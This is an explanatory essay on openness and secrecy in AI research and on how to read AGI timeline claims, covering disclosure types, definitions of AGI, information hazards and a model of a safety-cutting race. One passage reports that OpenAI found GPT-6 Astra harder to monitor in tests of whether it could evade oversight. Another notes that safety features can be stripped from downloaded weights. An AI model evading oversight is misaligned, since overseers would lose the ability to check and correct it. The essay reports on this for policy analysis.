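# Openness, secrecy and hype in AI research and in claims about when AGI will arrive

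## What AI research can disclose, and what a timeline claim says

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) produces ideas, computer programs, trained models and test results. Openness means making these available to people outside the group that produced them, and secrecy means deliberately withholding them, whether for safety, commercial advantage or some other reason. Researchers disagree about how much openness is wise, how soon AI will match people across most cognitive work (a level the field calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI), and how far to believe companies that announce it is close. A timeline claim is a statement of when AGI, or some other specified level of AI, will arrive.

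A practical problem in both disagreements is that many of the people best placed to know how fast AI is advancing work for companies that keep much of what they know private.

### What a project can disclose

A project can be open about some things and closed about others. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (*Global Policy*, 2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about science, source code and data from openness about safety techniques, capabilities, and an organisation's goals and plans. His list omits the trained model, which a developer can also release or withhold, so a current version should add it.

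The scientific ideas are how a network is laid out, what procedure trains it, and why the researchers think it works. Source code is the program that puts these ideas into practice. The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) pointed out in *Clopen AI* that a neural network's results can be hard to reproduce from the paper without the code, because the network's many settings are difficult to tune and because computers differ. Krakovna also suggested that a developer might publish the code that defines what a system is optimising for and withhold the code that does the optimising, which would let outsiders judge the objective without learning how to build the system.

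Training data are the texts, images and other records a model learns from. The weights are the numbers that training produces, often many billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer. A model has open weights if anyone may download them, even if the data and the training code stay private.

Capability results are measurements of what a system can do. Bostrom put a developer's expectations about further progress in the same category, so a timeline claim counts as a disclosure under his scheme. A company can share forecasts freely without disclosing the work behind them. Safety methods are techniques for controlling a system and finding its risks. Goals and plans include what the organisation is trying to build and who governs it.

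Each item also comes in degrees. Bostrom described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", meaning that each item gets its own score. He noted that even the most open large laboratories of his day could in principle have been more open, by installing cameras and microphones and letting outsiders follow their meetings live. The separate scores matter because an argument for sharing one item may fail for another. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was almost unambiguously good, but openness about code was much more doubtful in the long run.

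OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company disclosed that it had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do the computing) at its site in Texas, and that other models had a significant role in supervising the training. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, its label for a model that can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether the model could evade oversight, a decline that the company called serious.

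OpenAI shared less in other respects. It reserved the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. It used a staged release, making the model available first to selected organisations and planning to add paying ChatGPT customers and software developers some days later. Developers use Astra through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers while the model stays with OpenAI. None of the access routes Axios listed involves downloading the weights. A rival who learned the GPU count would know the scale of the training run but nothing about the data.

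OpenAI had announced a mixture of this kind in its 2018 charter, writing that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The charter also made the company's goals public, which can change. In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles*, which put less emphasis on AGI, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported. In the new principles, the company promised to be transparent about changes to its operating principles.

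None of this shows an outsider how much a company has left unpublished. Krakovna observed that it is difficult to verify how far a company is sharing its technical information. The difficulty is inherent, because outsiders see what the company released and have nothing to compare it with.

### Where disclosures appear

The value of a disclosure depends partly on who checked it before publication. Peer-reviewed journals and conferences send manuscripts to specialists, who judge whether the methods support the conclusions and can ask for changes or recommend rejection. These reviewers work mostly from the text and seldom rerun experiments. For a very large model they usually could not, because they would need either the weights or a comparable training budget.

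A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post on a public server before peer review, or without it. Moderators typically check that it is on topic and looks like research, but they leave readers to judge whether it is correct. The real test is whether the method works when other groups later try it, which they can do faster if the authors released their code. Bostrom remarked that the big companies did this for some of their papers but not all.

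A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. The developer picks the tests, runs most of them and decides what to publish. Some cards include findings from outside evaluators. Readers can reasonably give those findings more weight, though the developer still decides how much access the evaluators get.

A company post is shorter and is written to sell a product. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. To confirm such a figure rather than take the company's word for it, a reader needs the problems, the same version of the model, and the test conditions, such as which tools the model could use and how many attempts it had.

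People can post claims on social media and internet forums without anyone checking them first, and the claims can become exaggerated as others repeat them. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) described rumours that OpenAI had already made its breakthrough in secret. A post by an AI writer who goes by the name Gwern Branwen had fuelled the rumours, but he had claimed only that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough, because its new reasoning models could produce data for training better ones.

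When executives give dates for AGI, they often do so in interviews or on stage. Interviewers sometimes press for details, but the conversation produces no data that a third party could examine.

### What counts as AGI

A predicted date for AGI is only as clear as the meaning of AGI, which has changed over time. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, traced the term to a small group of researchers who kept working on "thinking machines" in the 1990s, when the idea was out of fashion. Their focus was generality, which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser is separate from how intelligent a system is. He said a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. By that definition AGI has already arrived, as Agüera y Arcas and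 the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023.

Most people who forecast AGI mean something harder. The best-known definition, in OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Several of its terms are loose. "Most" could mean most occupations, most tasks or most of the wage bill, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the definition also contains "a value judgement" about which work is economically valuable.

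Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI by the highest human achievements. In January 2026 he told Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that a system counts as AGI only if it can match people in every cognitive ability, "and I mean all". It would have to be capable of creating a new theory, as Einstein did with general relativity, or a new genre of art, not just solving a problem in physics. Hassabis also included physical intelligence, the kind of control athletes have over their bodies. He thought such a system was five to ten years away.

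The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, and needed a definition of AGI that a survey could use. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports AGI results from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It can outperform a 90th-percentile human professional, by the standard of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation, and it costs no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour.

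These definitions can't be ranked from easy to hard. Software that beat nine in ten professionals at every desk job, at a modest price, but never originated anything on the scale of relativity would meet the Institute's definition and fail Hassabis's. Hassabis could call a system with Einstein's originality and an athlete's body AGI even if it cost a thousand times as much to run as a person, but the Institute's panel would have to say no. So two forecasters who give different years may agree entirely about the pace of progress.

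The definitions also differ in who decides whether AGI has arrived. The Institute asks whether more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify who decides. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether the model qualified.

### The four parts of a timeline claim

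A complete timeline claim includes an event, a date, a probability and the evidence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has supplied all four. He sees a 50% chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He gave his evidence in an earlier interview, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered in *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. Legg had published the forecast on his blog in late 2011, reasoning that computing power and the world's stock of data would both grow exponentially for decades. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

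Even here, the predicted event may have changed. IT之家 described it as human-level AI, while later reports describe it as "minimal" AGI, with full AGI following three to six years later. If these are different things, the event has become easier to achieve while the date and percentage have stayed the same.

Hassabis has changed his date for AGI. In January 2026 he said it was five to ten years away, and that spring he said 2030 "plus or minus a year". *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), compares this change with the January definition. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) then reported an estimate of two to three years. A forecaster may revise an estimate after learning something new, but a reader can attribute the revision to faster progress only if the definition stayed the same.

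The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave an 80% chance that a majority of panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Quoted without that assumption, "2050" is easy to misread as the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying each chance by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are rough, because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly, but they put even odds some way after 2050.

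A percentage may also be an estimate of progress rather than a probability. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, estimated in August 2026 that the company had come about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) rightly noted that no scale exists for measuring this. Chen's figure is a guess, and it gives neither a date for AGI nor the probability of reaching it.

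Many public statements leave most of the four parts open. In September 2025 Altman said that he would be very surprised if, "by the end of this decade, by 2030", the world did not have "extraordinarily capable models", as the Fortune reporter Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) recounted. The date is nearly firm, give or take the year 2030 itself. "Very surprised" stands in for a probability. The event could be almost anything. A testable version might read:

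> There is a 90% probability that a majority of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel will agree before 1 January 2031 that AGI exists by the panel's 2026 definition. The forecast is based on the published test results of models released between November 2022 and September 2025.

This version has resolution criteria, conditions fixed in advance that decide whether the forecast came true, but it also contains choices that Altman never made. "Extraordinarily capable" could instead mean only that a model succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The panel's median expert gives that event even odds by 2030 or earlier, while the panel's answers on AGI imply a chance below 20% by that date. Altman's sentence fits both events, so in 2031 he could claim success on the easier reading, his critics could declare failure on the harder one, and no fact about AI would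 settle the disagreement.

Rewording a timeline claim can fix a vague event, date or probability, but it cannot supply evidence. Legg's forecast rests on trends in computing power and data that outsiders can look up and dispute. He has also proposed a test for AGI in which human teams spend months searching a system for weaknesses, with full access to every detail, which only the developer can grant. Altman's more recent forecasts give outsiders much less to check. He told TIME in August 2026 that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of the year, so he is both the forecaster and the judge of whether it happens. A few days later, in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he promised far more capable models soon and asked the public to "take our word for it". He may have been right, and he had certainly seen things his audience had not. What can outsiders conclude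 from a claim when the person making it withholds the evidence?

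## The case for publishing AI research

Scientists have long distrusted results whose methods are kept secret. The economist Paul David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science” and the Balance between Private Property*, observed that people find a result less dependable when its method "cannot or will not be disclosed", because it then looks more like magic than knowledge. He traced the practice of open science to the 16th and 17th centuries. But companies do much of today's AI research, and a tradition that suits universities may not suit them, so advocates of openness have to show what publication would achieve there.

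### Findings as common property

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) is the classic account of what scientists believe they owe one another. He inferred these norms from scientists' habits, writings and indignation at colleagues who broke them. One of the four norms was "communism", by which he meant common ownership. He argued that every finding depends on earlier work, so it belongs to the whole community, and the discoverer keeps only recognition and esteem. Boyle's law, for example, is named after Boyle, but neither he nor his heirs could control who used it.

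Merton called secrecy "the antithesis" of the norm that scientific findings belong to the community. His example was Henry Cavendish, a brilliant scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. Aldous Huxley thought such a man "selfish and anti-social", even though Cavendish had no ulterior motive.

Merton also believed that scrutiny by fellow experts, rather than unusual virtue, kept fraud in science rare. He warned that scientists are more tempted to make irresponsible claims when they deal mainly with laypeople, who often can't tell a sound claim from a spurious one. An executive who announces on stage that AGI is near is speaking to that kind of audience.

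The norm of publishing findings already conflicted with commerce in 1942, when Merton cited an 1897 US court decision which held that someone who invents something "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". His account explains why scientists feel bound to publish, but it gives companies no reason to feel the same.

### Why being first makes scientists disclose

A moral norm alone might not persuade ambitious people to give away their best work. In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), the economists Partha Dasgupta and David argued that the way science rewards people also pushes them to share. David set out the reasoning step by step in a later essay.

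Any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so society gains most when everyone has it. But an idea is hard to sell, because buyers want to know what they are getting before they pay, and once they know, they already have some of the benefit. Universities and public funders therefore pay researchers for their effort, but also for results, since turning up at the laboratory shows little about the quality of someone's thinking. Unlike a second ton of coal, a second paper that repeats a finding is worth much less than the first, so the rewards go to whoever got there first. Researchers establish that they were first by publishing, which gives them a selfish reason to follow the norm of openness.

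Dasgupta and David concluded that this system worked "rather well" at increasing reliable knowledge, although the race for priority wasted resources. Commercial research has different incentives. Their earlier paper, *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985), contrasted scientists, who add to a public stock of knowledge, with technologists, who earn private returns from it. David thought society needed both groups.

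Large AI companies employ people who want scientific credit, but they also sell products that rivals would like to copy. In 2016 Krakovna thought it would be impractical for developers to release no code at all, because AI researchers had strong incentives to share some of it for recognition and so that others could replicate their work. Those incentives weaken if an employer pays very well for work it keeps secret.

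### The exceptions scientists accept

Even strong supporters of openness allow some secrecy. In *Openness versus Secrecy in Scientific Research*, the ethicist David Resnik (2005) called openness one of the most important principles of science, but accepted secrecy to protect priority, credit and intellectual property, to guard the privacy of research participants, and to reduce threats to security.

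Most of these reasons for secrecy are temporary. In a related chapter, *Some recent challenges to openness and freedom in scientific publication*, Resnik defended researchers who hold back data they have not yet confirmed. He cited cold fusion as a warning. Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, before peer review and with incomplete descriptions of their methods, and scientists around the world tried and failed to repeat it. Resnik thought that researchers should share their data once they have published and received credit, unless doing so would violate someone's privacy. Patent applications also become public eventually. Privacy and security may justify secrecy for longer, because the danger may last as long as the information does.

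Resnik was stricter about universities than about companies. In 1995 the drug company Boots made Betty Dong, a university pharmacologist whose study it had funded, withdraw a paper reporting that its thyroid drug was no better than cheaper generics. Resnik argued that universities should refuse contracts that let a sponsor block publication. But he thought it unwise to forbid such contracts inside private laboratories, because businesses need trade secrets to compete. Under his position, an AI developer could keep a training method secret but could not block publication of a university study it had funded.

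The scientific norm of openness doesn't settle whether AI companies should publish their research. *The value of openness in open science*, a philosophical article, argues more broadly that the optimal amount of openness is less than the maximum, because openness competes with other things scientists value. The case for publishing AI research therefore has to rest on specific benefits.

### Papers and weights

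In arguments about "open AI", some people mean publishing papers and others mean releasing weights. In a guide to the debate written after the White House's October 2023 order on AI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that "open models" usually means open weights. Unlike most advocates, it reserved "open source" for models whose licences meet the established criteria for open-source software. The licence for Meta's Llama 2 did not meet those criteria.

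Using a new training method described in a paper takes data, engineers and a lot of computing power, but people who download a trained model's weights can skip most of that. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data, with far less computing power than the original training took. But weights reveal little about how the developer made the model. CSET pointed out that researchers typically need access to nearly all of a model's components and to the development process to replicate it.

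A company that offers a model through an API can respond to a mistake by changing the model or shutting it off, but it cannot recall weights it has released. A published idea cannot be recalled either, but its readers must still build something before they can use it.

### The premises

The argument for publishing AI research has five premises:

1. It lets others build on results.
2. It exposes errors.
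3. It spreads power and benefits beyond a few firms.
4. It lets the public and governments see what is coming.
5. It helps defenders and safety researchers.

These arguments are independent, so refuting one does not refute the others. Yann LeCun, probably the best-known advocate of open AI, has endorsed several. According to the biographical note to LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he is a professor at New York University and was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta's research division. He now chairs AMI Labs, which presents itself as an alternative to increasingly closed laboratories, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*. He therefore has a commercial interest in openness, and his rivals have one in secrecy.

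The premise about building on results is David's case for open science applied to AI. He expected disclosure to reduce duplicated effort and to put knowledge into the hands of people with skills and equipment that the discoverer lacks. Publishing a paper has these benefits only if readers can carry out the method and will do something with it that the original laboratory would not soon have done itself. Releasing a model's weights has them only if people who adapt the model learn something new about AI, rather than just turning it into more products. The gains must also exceed any loss of investment, since CSET warned that free models could reduce the revenue that pays for expensive research. The case also assumes that faster progress is desirable, which people worried about a race would dispute.

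LeCun thinks a laboratory can't call its work research unless it publishes, because it will otherwise fool itself with internal hype, according to TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*. Publishing prevents this only if outsiders get enough detail to find mistakes that the laboratory's own staff would miss, and take the trouble to look. Dasgupta and David's account gives some reason to doubt that they will look, since a system that rewards being first offers little credit for repeating someone else's experiment. Releasing a model's weights would help critics test claims about how the model behaves, but not claims about why a training method worked.

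### Does openness spread power?

LeCun's political argument starts from the expectation that AI systems will soon "mediate everyone's digital diet". If people get most of their news and answers through AI assistants, the few companies that own the assistants will greatly influence what everyone reads. CSET quoted LeCun as rating the dangers of such proprietary systems "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from misuse of open ones. He still seemed to hold this view in his 2026 keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week. Doug Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI* and took LeCun to be saying that fears about AI are being exaggerated, probably to bring about regulation that will destroy open alternatives.

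Krakovna described a related worry that a single company might both create AGI and determine its values. One can share that worry without accepting LeCun's view of other people's motives.

A published method may be very expensive to use, even though the paper is free to read. A company with a computing site like the one OpenAI used for Astra could try a published improvement at full scale, while a university could try it only on a much smaller model. Publication might therefore widen the gap between them. In *Philosophy of Open Science*, the philosopher Sabina Leonelli (2023) similarly argues that treating openness in science as merely sharing resources may make existing injustices worse.

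Openness also benefits those who don't share their own work. When two groups published versions of the human genome in 2001, the public consortium put its data in a free database, but the private company Celera refused to. As Resnik recounted, Celera let non-profit researchers download its data on condition that they did not distribute or commercialise them, and it required commercial users to negotiate. An AI company can likewise read its rivals' published research without publishing any of its own.

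Advocates can reply that papers still spread power among those able to use them. If six companies rather than one can build the most capable systems, no single owner determines those systems' values, even though most of the world still depends on the six. They can add that open weights overcome much of the objection, because the developer has already paid for the training. A hospital or a small country could run and adapt such a model without anyone's permission. CSET cautioned that many organisations would still lack the data or computing power to do this well, and that a handful of companies had produced many of the popular open models. Those companies can stop releasing new models at any time, and open weights give users little say over what they build next.

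Releasing weights also gives power to people who will abuse it, and the developer can't take it back. The Centre for the Governance of AI, also quoted by CSET, argued that the risks of releasing some highly capable near-future models might be "sufficiently extreme" to outweigh the benefits. LeCun's supporters could answer that concentrated power is hard to reverse too, since a company that controls what people read can influence any attempt to regulate it. That is a serious answer, but it makes the case for release depend on how dangerous each model is. LeCun made his comparison more than two years before OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. The argument from power is a good reason to release the weights of models whose misuse would do limited harm, but it can't justify releasing every model, however capable.

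### Does it let the public see what is coming?

Companies often learn about the harms of their products before anyone else does. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) note that "the data necessary for scientific progress are generated and controlled by the same industry" that governments might regulate. The industry's scientists generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Leaked documents revealed that Meta had researched Instagram's effects on teenagers' mental health and had not disclosed findings of harm. AI developers have the same control over their data and the same reasons to withhold such findings, although this evidence mostly concerns social media and leaks don't show how much other research stays hidden.

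A sceptic could accept all this and still oppose publication. A government can require companies to report dangerous capabilities confidentially, which would warn officials without informing rivals or criminals. This might even produce better information, because a company that chooses what to publish can mislead people without fabricating anything. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Facebook study that found much less hate speech after the platform banned several important accounts, although hate speech was already falling elsewhere. They knew of no published Facebook study of a measure that had failed.

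The choice of statistical standards can also favour the company. When Meta's researchers measured benefits to well-being, they accepted a lenient threshold, a p-value below 0.1. A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if there were really no effect. A collaboration studying the 2020 US election found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of comparisons raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers judged the result not significant. The correction is good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta did not apply the same standard to its work on benefits.

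When a danger is reported to officials confidentially, outsiders can't tell whether the officials understood the report or acted on it. The officials may need independent experts to interpret it, and voters can't judge a government's response to a danger they have never heard of. Such secrecy can last for years, as it did in the tobacco industry. In the 1980s two scientists at Philip Morris, Victor DeNobel and Paul Mele, found that nicotine was highly addictive. According to Resnik, the company forced them to withdraw a paper, dismissed them and closed their laboratory. They told Congress about their findings in 1994, after a congressman had arranged their release from a secrecy agreement.

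The public needs unfavourable test results and warnings of new capabilities far more than it needs training methods. Krakovna grouped goals and forecasts as "strategic" information and, citing Bostrom, thought sharing it was likely to be beneficial in both the short and the long run. Open weights let anyone examine a model, but the developer can no longer see how people use it, and many of them will modify it in private. A government that wants to know how AI will soon affect its citizens should ask for the test results first.

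### Does it help defenders?

CSET gave the standard argument that if more people can examine a model, more people can find and fix its flaws. Open weights are especially useful because they let safety researchers study the numbers inside a model and retrain it to see what changes, while users of a closed model can do only what the developer permits. LeCun called the benefits of open AI "overwhelming" and listed safety among them.

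Flaws in an AI model that people can download are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used program, its maintainers can issue a corrected version, and users who want protection will install it. A developer can also issue a corrected model, but a criminal who has downloaded the old one has good reason to keep it, and can remove its safety features by fine-tuning. So a flaw that researchers publish may help attackers for years after the developer has fixed it.

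Advocates can argue that attackers may find the flaw anyway, and that secrecy then leaves only the defenders ignorant. If certain requests can make a model reveal customers' data, a bank that uses the model needs to know, because it can change its own system even if every old copy of the model keeps the flaw. This argument is strongest for papers that describe a defence, or a flaw that users can guard against. It is much weaker for releasing weights when the likely victims never chose to use the model and can't protect themselves from those who do.

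Developers can also give defenders access without giving it to everyone, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions. But the company then chooses who examines its model, and an independent researcher with an unwelcome theory might never get access. Open weights would let that researcher start work the same day, but they would also give the model to anyone who wanted to use it against other people.

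## The case for withholding dangerous results

Researchers who keep a result secret for safety's sake assume that it would help someone do harm, that secrecy will keep it from that person for a useful length of time, and that secrecy will hinder that person more than it hinders people trying to prevent the harm. They also assume that every other group with the same result will stay quiet. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. The last one was wrong in 1939, when some nuclear physicists tried to keep their results secret and another group published.

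### True information that does harm

People who favour withholding dangerous results usually call the danger an information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined this as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or lets someone cause it. The definition doesn't cover harm from false information.

Bostrom used the term data hazard for information whose details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard doesn't require such details, because a capable developer who learns that splitting atoms could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest. Showing that something is possible can have the same effect. An attention hazard can arise even if the information is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and experts who keep discussing one of them make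 the choice easier.

Withholding a model's weights and code guards mainly against the data hazard. If the developer still announces what the model can do, rivals learn that a method exists and roughly what they could gain by finding it.

Secrecy can draw attention too. An adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and spend more effort on it. Bostrom's example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

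Bostrom catalogued harms but did not try to estimate how often they outweigh the benefits of knowledge. He thought the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing. When a response is needed, a laboratory might do less of the dangerous research, or publish more if the danger comes from people knowing only part of the truth. He also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote in an essay on national security that access to secrets is many insiders' chief source of power, so they unsurprisingly see publication as a threat. Bostrom also thought that norms of truthful reporting were fragile and that making exceptions for convenience could damage them. He called this a norm hazard and considered it perhaps the best reason for refusing to compromise on openness.

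### Openness now and openness later

In his later paper on openness in AI, Bostrom reached different conclusions for the near and distant future. In the near term he favoured almost any increase in openness, because code and ideas cost little to copy and more people could then use them. He excepted a few applications, such as the code for autonomous weapons. He was less sure about a somewhat longer period. A law or custom that forced every company to share its ideas might discourage investment, but a single laboratory that chose to share its basic research would probably speed up progress. It would also find hiring easier, because the most capable young researchers have the most to gain from displaying their work.

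His main doubts about openness concerned the last stage before someone builds superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. He worried that its designers might not be able to make it do what they intended, which he called the control problem, and that the people it empowered might not use it for the common good, which he called the political problem.

Openness could make the control problem worse by shrinking the front-runner's lead. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in data and computing power, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose that building and testing a safety mechanism takes six months after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can do this and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead can't. If many competitors are close behind, at least one of them will probably go ahead without the mechanism.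 The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

This argument assumes that the leader would use a long lead to be careful. A reckless leader with a long lead is more dangerous than one whose careful rivals can catch up. The argument also assumes that secret methods account for much of the lead. If the lead comes mostly from having more computing power, publishing the methods will do less to help rivals catch up.

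Bostrom recognised that openness also has long-term benefits. Developers get more objective feedback on a system's capability than on its safety, so they can fool themselves about safety more easily. Outsiders may therefore be especially useful in safety work. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But it spreads powerful AI among more independent actors, who would find it harder to coordinate. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, each additional actor adds to the chance that someone will use it.

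So his long-run verdict depended on what a developer shares. He favoured openness about goals and governance, and about safety techniques as long as sharing them did not reveal too much else. He saw mixed effects from openness about capabilities, which helps society prepare but might intensify the race. He suggested that a project might share its science and code at first and stop later, because rivals would probably learn today's methods before the final stage anyway. But he acknowledged that a developer that reserves the right to stop sharing can't credibly promise to share advanced AI with everyone.

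Whether to withhold results also depends on how much weight future generations get. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives, even a modest delay would matter a great deal to someone who gives priority to people alive now. Such a person might also welcome a closer race between AI developers, because that makes it more likely that many people will get some of the benefits. Each person would gain far more from getting a small share of an enormously rich future than from having that share enlarged.

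Someone who counts future people equally would see a few years' delay as a small loss compared with an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically losing humanity's potential. On that view, Bostrom thought a tighter race looked harmful on balance. Someone who gives priority to people alive now could share every forecast about AI and still disagree about publishing. They would accept more risk in return for speed, but would still have reason to take the danger seriously, because a catastrophe would kill people alive now too.

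### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A high *µ* means that capability matters a lot compared with skimping on safety.

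Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by 0.3, and enmity is 1, so the runner-up gets nothing if the leader wins. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing just under 0.2, which would give the runner-up almost a 20% chance of success. The leader can remove this incentive by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, because the runner-up would then have to give up safety entirely to win. The leader therefore wins with a 70% chance of causing a disaster.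 In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

A team that knows nobody's capability, not even its own, can't tell whether it is in a close contest. If it knows only its own capability, it takes more risks the weaker it is. For enmity of 1 and *µ* of 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster:

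| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Knowing every team's capability can be less dangerous than knowing only their own. With two teams, and enmity and *µ* both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's.

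These results concern knowledge of teams' capabilities and don't directly apply to publishing methods. Capabilities are fixed in the model, so no team can copy another's work. If the model were extended so that publication brought teams' capabilities closer together, the leader's lead would shrink and its safety level would fall, as Bostrom feared. But publishing a safety technique that slows development less could have the opposite effect. The model can't represent that benefit because it assumes that a given level of safety always slows a team by the same amount.

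The model also leaves out governments and outside evaluators, who might use published test results to stop a reckless team. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and in their model less enmity always means less danger. The percentages are useful for comparing situations within the model, but they don't estimate the risk from any real race.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would lead there. Companies that announce scores on shared tests when they launch an AI model are now somewhat removed from that case. The 2013 model can't establish whether this has made them less careful, which is an empirical question.

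### Attackers and defenders

Even without a race, publication can do harm if it helps criminals or hostile governments misuse AI. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research would help such attackers more than defenders. They thought AI researchers, who were then arguing about OpenAI's delayed release of its GPT-2 model, had borrowed too many assumptions from computer security.

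Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker, wait for a fix, and then publish. This often works well because ordinary software is easy to correct and attackers might have found the flaw anyway.

Other kinds of flaw are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He admitted that no simple remedy would be completely effective except giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing such flaws was normal. Nuclear engineering is an even clearer case. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping anyone protect against a nuclear attack.

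Shevlane and Dafoe argued that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. They cited a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. It worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms.

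Attackers can also learn to evade detection software. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help others detect such articles. They found that after a detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering before publishing.

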